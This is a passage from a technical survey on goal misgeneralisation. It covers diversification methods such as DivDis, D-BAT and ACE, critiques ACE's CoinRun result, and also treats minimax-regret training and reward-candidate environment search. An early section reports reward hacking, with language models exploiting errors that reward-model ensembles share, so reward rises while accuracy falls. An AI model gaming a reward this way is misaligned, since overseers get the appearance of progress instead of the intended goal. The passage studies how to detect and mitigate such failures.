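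Other recent methods do not use a posterior. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) objects that inverse reward design assumes the written reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour, and that people find it hard to supply Bayesian priors. Its method trains an agent on the written reward and asks a person to compare the agent's runs with those of a reference policy. A neural network then learns a correction to the reward, mostly by lowering the reward for behaviour the person disliked, and the process repeats. On tasks where the written reward led to bad behaviour, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But a person can correct bad behaviour only after the agent shows it, so training on a map without lava cannot reveal how the reward should treat lava.

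Inverse reward design also assumes an agent that pursues whatever reward it receives. In CoinRun the written reward was correct, and the network still learned to run to the right. If the feature list included the coin and the right-hand end of the level, the posterior would cover both rewards. But their weights would depend on a prior about what designers tend to want, which is little help in predicting which of the two a network is more likely to learn.

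## ACE in CoinRun: a network that proposes two rewards

Inverse reward design starts from a list of features, and Stuart Armstrong had asked for a method that needs no such list. In 2023, he and his colleagues reported one called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which takes in CoinRun images and returns two candidate rewards, one for going right and one for getting the coin. His company, Aligned AI, treated the algorithm as proprietary, but in the paper he and his colleagues place it in a family of published methods called *diversification*, which train several models to fit the same labels in different ways.

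### Why extra reward models repeat the same mistake

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained on the same task, usually differing only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Training pushes them all to agree on the labelled data but doesn't push them to disagree on other data. If the training process is biased towards one explanation of the labels, every member is likely to learn that explanation.

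Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, tested this with collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph of an object. During training, any one picture was enough to predict the label. The team trained 32 networks from different seeds and repeated the experiment five times. Every network used the digit and ignored the rest. On test collages where only one of the other pictures was informative, even the best of the 32 was right about half the time, which is chance.

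Ensembles of reward models for language have the same weakness. *Helping or Herding* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles work better than single models, especially if their members were pretrained separately. But all the members shared some errors, and a language model trained on the ensemble's reward still exploited them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models judged answers to maths problems, and their average judgment served as the reward. Accuracy improved at first but fell with longer training, while the reward kept rising.

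*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) contains a theorem that covers both outcomes. If the members' errors average out to zero, the gap between the result of training on the ensemble and the best possible result shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of members, so quadrupling the membership roughly halves the gap. If the members share a bias, the result still converges, but to whatever is best under the biased reward.

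Disagreement between members can't reveal such a bias either, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains. If five models each overrate an answer by 3 points, their average is 3 points too high and their scores are identical.

### Two heads and a penalty for agreeing

DivDis, a method from Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, adds the missing pressure. It uses one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head has to predict the labels of the training data. The network also sees unlabelled examples from the new situation, and a penalty discourages the heads from making related predictions there. Training minimises

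Σᵢ fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(fᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

- fit(fᵢ) is the error of head i on the labelled data.
- I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the *mutual information* between two heads on the unlabelled data, summed over pairs of heads. It measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's, and is zero if the predictions are statistically independent.
- The KL term measures how far a head's overall mix of predictions is from an expected mix p(y), such as the mix of training labels. It stops a head from giving every new example the same label.
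- λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

In the five-cell corridor, for example, the labelled pictures have the coin in cell 5 and show the agent in each cell equally often, so one label in five is a 1. The unlabelled pictures have the coin in cell 2 and also show the agent in each cell equally often. Suppose the first head has learned "reach the right wall" (W). The table gives the penalties in bits, with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 and the pair counted once, for five possible second heads that all fit the labels perfectly.

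| Second head's prediction on the new pictures | Mutual information | KL term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as W | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| "Reach the coin" (C) | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| The exact opposite of W | 0.72 | 1.20 | 1.92 |
| A 20% chance of a 1, every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C does far better than a second copy of W. The opposite of W does badly. A head that always predicts the opposite of another disagrees with it completely but relies on the same feature, which is partly why Lee and colleagues chose mutual information. The last row shows a weakness. A head that makes confident predictions on the training pictures and uncertain ones on all new pictures gets no penalty, even though it has learned nothing about coins.

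To pick a head after training, Lee and colleagues sort the unlabelled examples by how strongly the heads disagree, ask for labels for the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. They tested DivDis on photographs where every waterbird in training was on water and every landbird was on land. DivDis was right 82.4% of the time on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. Using the same labelling procedure to pick the better member of the ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, because neither member had learned to recognise the birds well enough.

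The method of Teney and colleagues needs no unlabelled data. It compares the models' *input gradients*, which describe how much a prediction would change if each part of the input changed slightly. At every training point, the penalty for two models is the dot product of their gradients,

∇g₁ · ∇g₂,

which is large when both respond to the same parts of the input.

Suppose a corridor model receives two numbers, c for being at the coin and w for being at the wall. They are equal in every training picture, so any prediction a·c + b·w with a + b = 1 fits the labels. The gradient of this prediction is (a, b). W, which predicts w, has gradient (0, 1), and C, which predicts c, has gradient (1, 0). The dot product of the gradients is 1 for two copies of W and 0 for W and C. The penalty is therefore lower for W and C, and computing it doesn't require a picture in which the coin has moved.

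On the collages, each of the four pictures was now used by some of the 32 models. The best model for house numbers was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 89.7% for a network trained on collages where only the house number was informative. For the photographs, the hardest of the four, the figures were 61.1% and 68.7%. But in Lee and colleagues' implementation, the gradient method got only 33.4% on the bird photographs, no better than an ordinary ensemble. Teney and colleagues stress that their method only supplies the options, and that choosing between them requires outside information.

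### How much disagreement to ask for

A third method, D-BAT (*Agree to Disagree*, 2022), trains the models one after another and pushes each new model to disagree with the earlier ones on every unlabelled example. In the corridor, it would push a model trained after W towards the exact opposite of W rather than towards C, because C and W agree on three of the five new pictures.

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the intended feature and the misleading one agreed in the unlabelled data. D-BAT worked best when they never agreed, and DivDis when they agreed half the time. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best setting. Switching from the best network architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Training more than two models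 did not meaningfully improve results.

They also prove that diversity alone does not guarantee a model that beats chance. For n unlabelled examples with two possible labels, there is always a set of 2n − 1 models in which no two agree on more than half the examples and none does better than chance. The compatible set is so large that its members can differ greatly from each other and all be wrong. If diversification finds C, it is because the network already tends to learn features such as coins and walls rather than arbitrary patterns, and the penalty only pushes the second head to a different one of these features.

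*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) publishes a loss function for ACE, with a patent pending, so others can now examine Aligned AI's approach. Oliver Daniels, the first author, had won Armstrong's $100 and doubted that ordinary ensembles would be diverse enough. The loss encourages disagreement that is *confident* and *selective*, meaning that it occurs on only some of the unlabelled examples.

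The user sets a lower bound on the *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled examples on which the two concepts differ. Suppose there are 100 unlabelled corridor pictures, 20 for each cell, and the bound is 0.2. The algorithm finds the 10 pictures that currently seem most likely to get a 0 from the first head and a 1 from the second, and trains the heads to give those labels with more certainty. It does the same for the 10 pictures most likely to get a 1 from the first head and a 0 from the second. The other 80 pictures don't affect this part of the loss. The algorithm repeats the selection as training proceeds.

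W and C differ on 40 of the 100 pictures, so they satisfy this loss perfectly, while the noncommittal head from the table no longer does. With a bound of 0.5, the algorithm would need 25 pictures of each kind but only 20 exist, so it would train the heads to mislabel the remaining five. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of concepts minimises their loss whenever the bound is no higher than the true rate of each kind of disagreement. For DivDis this holds only if the two concepts are statistically independent in the unlabelled data, and for D-BAT only if they always differ.

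On six image and text datasets, ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best when the mix rate was 0.1, and ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best at rates of 0.5 and above. In the original version of the bird task, where a few training photographs break the pattern, one head correctly classified the bird 92.8% of the time and the other correctly classified the background 90.7% of the time. DivDis was nearly as good on birds (91.0%) but much worse on backgrounds (72.9%), which matters because a method meant to list the possible proxies has to get both right.

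The opposite of W also satisfies the ACE loss in the corridor. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that heads may learn to disagree using unrelated features, as long as they still fit the labels. They also concede that their way of choosing the bound is somewhat ad hoc. The paper covers two-class classifiers, so it doesn't test whether the published loss would reproduce the CoinRun result.

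Unlabelled data can also help without producing several candidates. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a task in which a reward model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. In training, four of the five always came from the same category, such as fruit, so the model could learn "not fruit" instead of "odd one out". An ordinary reward model did about as well as guessing on other categories. A second model also trained on unlabelled examples from those categories, using a method meant to make the reward carry over between domains, and it learned the right rule. But this method returns a single reward, so a person has nothing to compare it with.

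### The CoinRun experiment

Armstrong and colleagues began with a standard agent, trained like the original CoinRun agents with the coin always at the right-hand end. ACE then went through these steps:

1. The agent collected examples from the training levels of situations that brought a reward and situations that didn't. Each example combined the last two images with a bar along the top, whose shade of grey encoded the agent's action.
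2. It explored 50 levels in which the coin had moved, going mainly right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. It received no reward information in these levels.
3. ACE compared the new images with the labelled ones and produced two reward functions, R₀ and R₁. R₀ corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and R₁ to getting the coin.
4. A person saw one high-scoring image for each function and picked the one that showed the right goal. This choice between two options is one bit of information.
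5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, with R₁ as its reward.
6. The team tested it on 50,000 different levels with the coin in random places.

The experiments also included a "prudent" agent, which skips the human choice and maximises the average of R₀ and R₁. The baseline program switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right.

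| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE's result as more than a four-fold improvement. They are comparing the margins in the last column (16.20 / 3.63 is about 4.5). ACE got the coin only 1.2 times as often as the standard agent, and it reduced the share of levels where the agent failed to get the coin by about a third, from 40.87% to 28.30%.

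Subtracting the baseline makes sense because a program that ignores the coin still runs into it more than half the time. But the ratio is very sensitive to the baseline's exact score. If a slightly better right-moving program had scored 58%, the same two agents would have shown a twelve-fold improvement.

The agents' behaviour supports the claim that ACE changed the goal. In one level, the standard agent leaves the coin behind and jumps against the right-hand wall forever, while the ACE agent turns back for the coin. In another level, where monsters stand behind the coin, the standard agent stays at the left, while the ACE agent goes straight to the coin, which it can reach before the monsters get near.

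### Has ACE solved the problem?

The evidence doesn't justify the word "Solving" in the paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*. With 50,000 test levels, chance differences between levels account for only a few tenths of a percentage point, so the gap between these particular agents is real. But the paper doesn't give the number of seeds, so we don't know whether another training run would produce the same gap. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can determine which proxy a maze agent learns.

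The 28.30% of levels where the agent didn't get the coin are also hard to interpret. In some, the agent may have pursued the wrong goal, and in others it may have pursued the coin but died on the way. The paper doesn't report results for an agent trained on the true reward with randomly placed coins, which would show how often a competent agent gets the coin. If that agent got 73% of the coins, ACE would have closed about nine-tenths of the gap between it and the standard agent, but if it got 95%, ACE would have closed only about a third.

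The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from that of extra practice. The ACE agent trained for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, while the standard agent never trained on such levels. Practice probably explains little of the gain, because those steps are only 0.05% of the 200 million in the original training. Giving a standard agent the same extra steps with R₀ as its reward would show how much practice contributes.

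Armstrong and colleagues say that ACE uses no new reward information in the new environment. This is true of the prudent agent, but the agent that got 71.70% also depended on a person's judgment of an image from the new levels. The training data left two equally plausible rewards, and that judgment supplied the one bit of information needed to choose between them.

The experimental setup also made the candidates easier for ACE to find. The unlabelled images came from the same kind of levels as the final test, so they already included the change that ACE would be tested on. This tends to make results look better than they would be after deployment. ACE produced two hypotheses, and the experimenters knew there were two to find. A factory robot's developers wouldn't know how many proxies fit its training data, or which unlabelled pictures would tell them apart. In the corridor, for example,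 50 more pictures with the coin in cell 5 wouldn't help to distinguish the proxies.

The images must also include moments when the two rewards differ. Each level has one coin, so at most 50 saved time steps could show the agent getting it, and at most 50 could show the agent first reaching the right-hand end. If the rewards differed only at those moments, and every run lasted 50 steps, for a total of 2,500, the mix rate would be at most 4%. The lower bound of 0.1 in the 2025 experiments would then be too high, unless someone first selected the useful frames.

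In the *Fortune* article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, Kahn (2023) reported that ACE itself tests which hypothesis best accounts for the new data, but in the paper a person made that choice. The article gives 59% as the score of the previous best software, but the paper gives that figure for the standard agent its own authors had trained. Armstrong told Kahn that he saw good progress with half as many examples, and that the company wanted the system to find the right objective the first time it encountered unfamiliar data.

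An independent team could try the published ACE loss in CoinRun, along with DivDis and D-BAT, whose code is public. It would need several seeds for each method, the ceiling and the extra-practice control described above, and unlabelled levels that differ from the test levels in more than their random layout. It should also let the method return more than two rewards, and run it on other games. Keys and chests would be a hard case, because a head that has to fit every label can't learn the "collect keys" reward. In the yellow-line maze, the two heads might learn to respond to the red and green channels. A person would then have to choose between pictures of a red line and a green line, although the designers wanted neither.

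Even so, the experiment improves on methods that begin with a list of candidate goals. The network proposed its two rewards without being given coins or right-hand ends as possible goals, and one of the two was good enough to train on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) assumes a reliable reward signal in the levels where the two goals call for different behavior, while ACE needs only images of those levels.

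### Asking a person or taking the average

Choosing between the two candidate rewards in CoinRun gained 16.20 points over the baseline. Averaging them gained 9.92 points, about 60% as much, and required no one's attention.

Averaging works well in CoinRun because the agent can often satisfy both rewards. Suppose the corridor had the same rule, so that a run ended at the coin but not at the wall. With the coin in cell 2, the agent in cell 3 and γ = 0.9, stepping left to the coin is worth 0.5 under the average of C and W. Going to the wall first and then to the coin is worth 0.78, with 0.45 from the wall and 0.33 from the coin. The prudent agent therefore goes to the wall first and reaches the coin four steps later than it would by going straight there.

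Under the original rule, where the wall also ends the run, the agent has to give up one of the rewards. It steps left for 0.5 instead of walking right for 0.45 only because the coin is nearer. If the distances were different, the choice could be too, because the average contains no information about which reward the designers meant. Averaging the rewards also differs from the worst-case planning of inverse reward design, under which both routes would be equally bad.

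If the candidates are direct opposites, their average is useless. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that conflicting rewards cancel out and leave the agent with nothing to learn from. The average also depends on the scale of each reward, so multiplying C by 10 would make C dominate W. In CoinRun, labels of 0 and 1 fix the scale, but demonstrations often don't determine it.

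Asking a person avoids these problems if the right reward is among the candidates and the person can recognise it. One image shows a situation that a reward function scores highly, but not how it scores other situations. For example, a function might match the labels when the coin is in cell 5 and otherwise reward the agent for being anywhere to the left of cell 3. Its sample image might well show the agent at a coin in cell 2, and a person would then approve the function. Showing several images per candidate, including low-scoring ones, would make this mistake less likely.

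With more candidate rewards, a few answers can set a weight for each candidate instead of selecting one. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) does this for language reward models. It adds 100 heads to a model with 2 billion parameters, making it only 0.03% larger, and uses one to five labelled comparisons from the target user or setting. Each head's weight is proportional to e^(−errors), so a head that gets all five comparisons right has about 148 times the weight of one that gets them all wrong.

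In one test, the plain average of the heads agreed with judgments about harmlessness 50.90% of the time. Reweighting raised this to 57.66%, while a model fine-tuned on harmlessness data reached 73.30%. The training doesn't force the heads to differ, so the method relies on random differences between them. According to the paper, the heads may collapse into one in some settings.

That would be a serious risk in a case like CoinRun. If 99 heads had learned to go right and one had learned to get the coin, the plain average would give 99% of the weight to "go right". Five comparisons that distinguish the two goals would give the coin head about 60% of the weight. If all 100 heads had learned to go right, no number of comparisons would recover the coin goal.

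*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) also learns a set of reward functions, but uses the spread of the set to represent disagreement between people. If 70% of people prefer one answer, 70% of the functions should score it higher. In the CoinRun training levels, everyone would prefer the run that ends at the coin, so a set made up entirely of "go right" rewards would match their preferences perfectly.

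## Minimax regret: finding environments where proxy and intended reward diverge

ACE needed only images of levels where the coin had moved. If designers can also compute the right reward in such levels, they can train the agent there, but they still have to find them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies training sets that contain a few of these levels. Its method uses a second program, the adversary, to pick the levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below the most it could have earned.

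That shortfall is the agent's regret, measured here in each level separately. If V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended reward, the regret is

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

In the five-cell corridor with the coin in cell 2 and the agent in cell 3, the best policy earns 1 and an agent that walks to the wall earns 0, so that agent's regret is 1. With the coin in cell 5 instead, the agent's regret is 0.

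Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. *Minimax regret* instead selects the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across all levels. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) turned this old decision rule into a training method. The method trains a second agent alongside the first and estimates regret as the difference between the two agents' returns.

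A simpler adversary would look for levels where the agent's return is low, but it could then wall off the goal. A regret-maximizing adversary gains nothing by building an unsolvable level, because both agents get no reward there and the estimated regret is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried the simpler adversary, in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. For most training mixes, the cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the levels this adversary collected, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

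### Levels that separate two goals

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended reward. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return under the intended reward. The definitions are asymmetric between the two rewards because they are meant to capture whether training in a level ever penalises an agent for following the proxy.

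Because of the words "at least one", a level can count as distinguishing even if an agent that runs right would get the coin. Suppose the coin is in cell 3 of the corridor and the agent starts in cell 2. Every run that gets past cell 2 ends at the coin, so no policy can earn the wall reward, and all policies are equally good under that reward. One of them walks between cells 1 and 2 forever and never gets the coin, so the level counts as distinguishing.

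Training and deployment differ in their mix of levels. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem covers ordinary training that stops once a policy's average return is within ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, some policy meets this condition but follows the proxy optimally in deployment, where it loses more than β × C.

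For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops once a policy is within 0.02 of the optimum. A policy that follows the proxy loses nothing in 99% of training levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most 0.01 and training can stop with it. If C is 0.5 and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, the policy's average loss in deployment is more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

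In this case, more precise training, to within 0.005 of the optimum, would exclude any policy that loses more than 0.5 in each distinguishing level, because such a policy has an average training loss above 0.005. But if α is zero, even perfectly precise training can't exclude it. Like the lemma of Friedl and colleagues, the theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy.

The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum loses at most ε in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. Because the agent can see the whole level, a single policy could act optimally in every level and have a worst regret of zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so in any mix of them. The policy that loses 0.45 in deployment isn't within 0.02 of the optimum, since its regret is above 0.5 in some levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues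 also prove that only policies within 0.02 of the minimax regret optimum stay within 0.02 of optimal under every possible mix.

Both theorems use the same ε, but the second applies it to the worst level instead of the average, which is much harder to achieve. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within 0.1 of the worst, the guaranteed limit on the loss rises from 0.02 to 0.12.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose some levels hide a prize worth 1 behind one of two identical doors. Every policy then has a worst-case expected regret of at least 0.5. A policy that needlessly loses 0.5 in every ordinary maze can therefore still be minimax optimal, and the guarantee only limits its loss in those mazes to 0.52. The adversary also has no incentive to choose levels without the doors. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax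 Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that learning does stall in this way, and that their refined objective keeps improving the policy in the other levels.

### Three mazes and a mouse

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three games modelled on the earlier maze experiments, each played on a 13×13 grid with random walls. The last column shows roughly what share of the training levels had to be distinguishing levels before ordinary training produced agents that pursued the intended goal.

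| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese | Top-left corner | Cheese placed at random | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese | Dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Agents trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in keys and chests. When distinguishing levels were rare, agents still did well in ordinary levels and competently pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than lacked skill. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels had prevented most failures, so the share needed varies by game.

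Ordinary training drew fresh levels at random from the fixed mix. The team compared it with two regret-based methods:

- *Prioritised level replay* (PLR) draws levels from the same mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high regret. The agent trains only on levels from the store.
- *ACCEL* does the same and also edits stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse. In the main experiments these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variants of a distinguishing level once the store contained it.

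Each method estimated regret in two ways. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return any run has achieved there. The exact estimate uses the true best return instead, which requires finding the shortest path in the cheese games and comparing 21,600 possible orders of collection in keys and chests.

When 1% of levels were distinguishing, every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese in the corner game, while ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner. ACCEL with exact regret did best. It still produced agents that pursued the intended goal in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000. PLR with the practical estimate was the weakest regret-based method overall.

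In the dish game with 0.1% distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing dish-seeking agents after 200 million steps. But when distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The dish game also shows how much the agent's input affects which proxy it learns. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, and the team marked the dish in six of them but the cheese in only one. When they marked the dish in only one grid, all methods were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Marking it in more grids made ordinary training much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. This fits the yellow-line experiments, where the colour channels mattered more than the designers had expected.

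### Where the regret-based methods failed

The worst failure was in keys and chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training, probably because of the estimate. Suppose the mouse could open three chests in a level, but it has spent its time on keys and never opened more than one chest. The true regret is two chests, before discounting. But the estimate compares the mouse's best result so far, one chest, with its current result, also one chest. This gives a regret of zero, so the adversary discards the level that would have exposed the problem.

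Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem is worse in larger environments. Their own estimate did better, but they designed it to improve generalisation and didn't test it on proxies. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead favours levels that the agent solves only some of the time. This could miss a proxy entirely, because an agent that always walks past the coin never solves the levels where the proxy and intended reward diverge.

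The adversary also found fewer distinguishing levels as they became rarer, and most of the methods failed once the share of these levels fell below some threshold. When the mix contained none, PLR and the standard version of ACCEL had no such levels to amplify, but a version of ACCEL whose edits could put the cheese anywhere still succeeded.

The team also took one agent from each training setup in the corner game and tested it in 122 copies of a maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some agents that succeeded on average had blind spots, positions where they did not reliably get the cheese although they did elsewhere.

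### Why the method needs no list of proxies

The formula for regret contains the intended reward and the agent's policy but no proxy, so the adversary only needs to find a level where regret is high. For example, an agent that seeks whatever is bright in the red channel will have high regret in any level where doing so reduces the intended reward it gets, even if nobody has thought of that proxy.

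Abdel Sadek and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the adversary has found them, for instance in a simulator. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, they suggest other approaches, such as letting the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

This assumption means the method still relies on some of the human knowledge it seems to avoid. ACCEL succeeded without any distinguishing levels in its training mix because someone had written an edit that moves the cheese. If the designers of a level generator never think of varying the cheese's position, the adversary can't vary it either. The designers have to include the feature that would expose the proxy, even if they don't have to name the proxy itself.

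The second assumption is that the reward signal is correct on distinguishing levels. Suppose the careless designer of the corridor wants the agent to reach the coin but writes down the wall reward. An agent that heads for the coin has high regret whenever the coin is in cell 2 and the agent starts in cell 3. The adversary will keep choosing that level until the agent learns to ignore the coin. Minimax regret makes an agent pursue the written reward more reliably, so it can make a mistake in that reward worse. Inverse reward design is meant to address such mistakes.

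### Searching with two candidates

A designer who doesn't trust the reward in new levels can still search for informative ones by using a candidate set. Take two candidate rewards, R₁ and R₂, with best policies π₁ and π₂. In level θ, each policy loses something by the other candidate's standard:

L₁(θ) = V₁(π₁; θ) − V₁(π₂; θ)

L₂(θ) = V₂(π₂; θ) − V₂(π₁; θ)

The search picks the level where the smaller of these losses is largest, so that mistaking one goal for the other loses a lot of reward whichever one is right. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) measures the same kind of loss in a fixed environment, where the adversary chooses a reward instead of a level.

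A hypothetical maze has nine squares in three rows, numbered 1 to 9 from the top left, and "the corner" means square 1. The candidate reward functions are "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner", and each gives a reward of 1 on arrival. A run ends when the agent reaches either place, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Mouse starts in | Cheese in | Corner-seeker's loss of cheese reward | Cheese-seeker's loss of corner reward | Smaller loss |
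|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 3, walled off | 0 | Up to 0.73 | 0 |
| 9 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the cheese is two steps away and worth 0.9, while the corner is four steps away and worth 0.9³, or 0.73. The search would choose the last row, where the mouse starts between the two goals and its first step shows which one it is pursuing. The search would avoid the walled-off cheese, as regret-based training does.

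With more than two candidates, the search can weight them by how plausible they are. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) find the lowest weighted average regret that any single policy can achieve in each environment, then choose the environment where this value is highest. An expert then demonstrates the task there, and the program updates the weights. With two equally likely candidates in the small maze, this value is half the smaller loss, or 0.5 in the last row.

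The two scores can disagree. If reaching the corner didn't end the run, the mouse could step left to the corner and then go back for the cheese, reaching it on the third step and earning 0.81. This compromise loses nothing under one candidate and 0.19 under the other, so the weighted score falls to about 0.1. A corner-seeker that stays in the corner still loses 1. Someone who wants a policy that is safe under both candidates can skip this level, but it is still an excellent test of which goal a trained agent has.

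Kleine Buening and colleagues located all three goal squares and most of the lava strips in a maze after watching two expert runs in each of three chosen mazes. Three random mazes were not enough, and some random mazes were impossible to solve. Choosing the environments helped less consistently in simulated movement tasks. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert, rewards learned from chosen environments scored 71 in new continuous mazes, compared with 53 for rewards learned from random ones. They also scored higher for a swimming robot (69 to 53), but slightly lower for a hopping one (52 to 56) and a running one (35 to 40).

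Amin and Singh found a clearer benefit in their 10×10 mazes, where the highest reward was 10. After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square was 0.27 with their greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random rules. The greedy rule had reached about 0.97 after 16 mazes.

### When to use which

Regret-based training suits tasks with a fast simulator and a reward that a program can compute correctly everywhere, as in a video game. It changes the agent's goal directly and can correct proxies nobody has thought of. But it needs millions of steps of feedback, took about twice as long as ordinary training in the cheese games, and doesn't show which proxy the agent was following.

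A candidate search works better when each answer takes a lot of time or effort, for example because a person has to demonstrate the task or judge the result. It also suits an agent that someone else trained, since the tester may have time for only a few trials. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares such a check to a driving test and proves that, under some conditions, a fixed number of questions is enough to verify an agent's values across infinitely many environments.

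Environments that look easy can still be informative. In the driving simulations of He and Dragan, a nearly empty road with two other cars exposed a reward that made the car crash. Finding such cases takes a lot of computation because the program must plan a route for every sampled reward in every candidate environment. With 1,000 rewards and 100 environments, that is 100,000 planning problems for each question.

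Like other methods that start from a list, a candidate search can miss a proxy that isn't on the list. If the only candidates in the yellow-line maze were "lines" and "yellow things", there would be no reason to test a green line as well as a red one. Designers with a good simulator could therefore use candidates only to decide what the level generator should vary. If a method like ACE proposed "the coin" and "the right-hand end" for CoinRun, they could let the coin move, and the adversary could then search the resulting levels for any other proxy that lowers the agent's reward.

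## Latent policy gradients: predicting which proxy an agent learns

Regret-based training can correct a proxy without anyone finding out what it was. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict the proxy instead. They use the goals an agent was rewarded for, and the order of those goals in training, to predict which objects it will go for in new mazes. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them.

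### 298 agents and 276 choices

Each maze is an 8×8 grid with random walls and a coloured shape in one of the free cells. In each training stage, the goal is one combination of colour and shape, such as a red cross. The training colours are black, red and blue, and the training shapes are cross, plus, diamond and ring. Some agents trained for one stage and others for two. A run ends when the agent reaches an object, or after 200 steps.

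Many training mazes contain only one object. In these mazes, "reach red things", "reach crosses" and "reach any object" are all perfect proxies for "reach red crosses". In other pipelines, the maze also contains a distractor, an object that isn't the goal. A red ring would rule out "reach red things" but not "reach crosses".

Brown and Young trained 298 agents from 190 such pipelines. They put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached, if any. The test objects combined four colours and six shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 pairs. Green, circles and hollow diamonds never appeared in training.

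To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, they used Elo scores, the system for ranking chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the predicted chance that the agent picks A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

An object with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance of being preferred, and one with a 400-point lead has a 91% chance. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs predicted its preferred object in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time, excluding near-ties. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to pluses and pluses to crosses, so this accuracy shows that the agents' preferences were largely coherent, even over colours and shapes they had never encountered.

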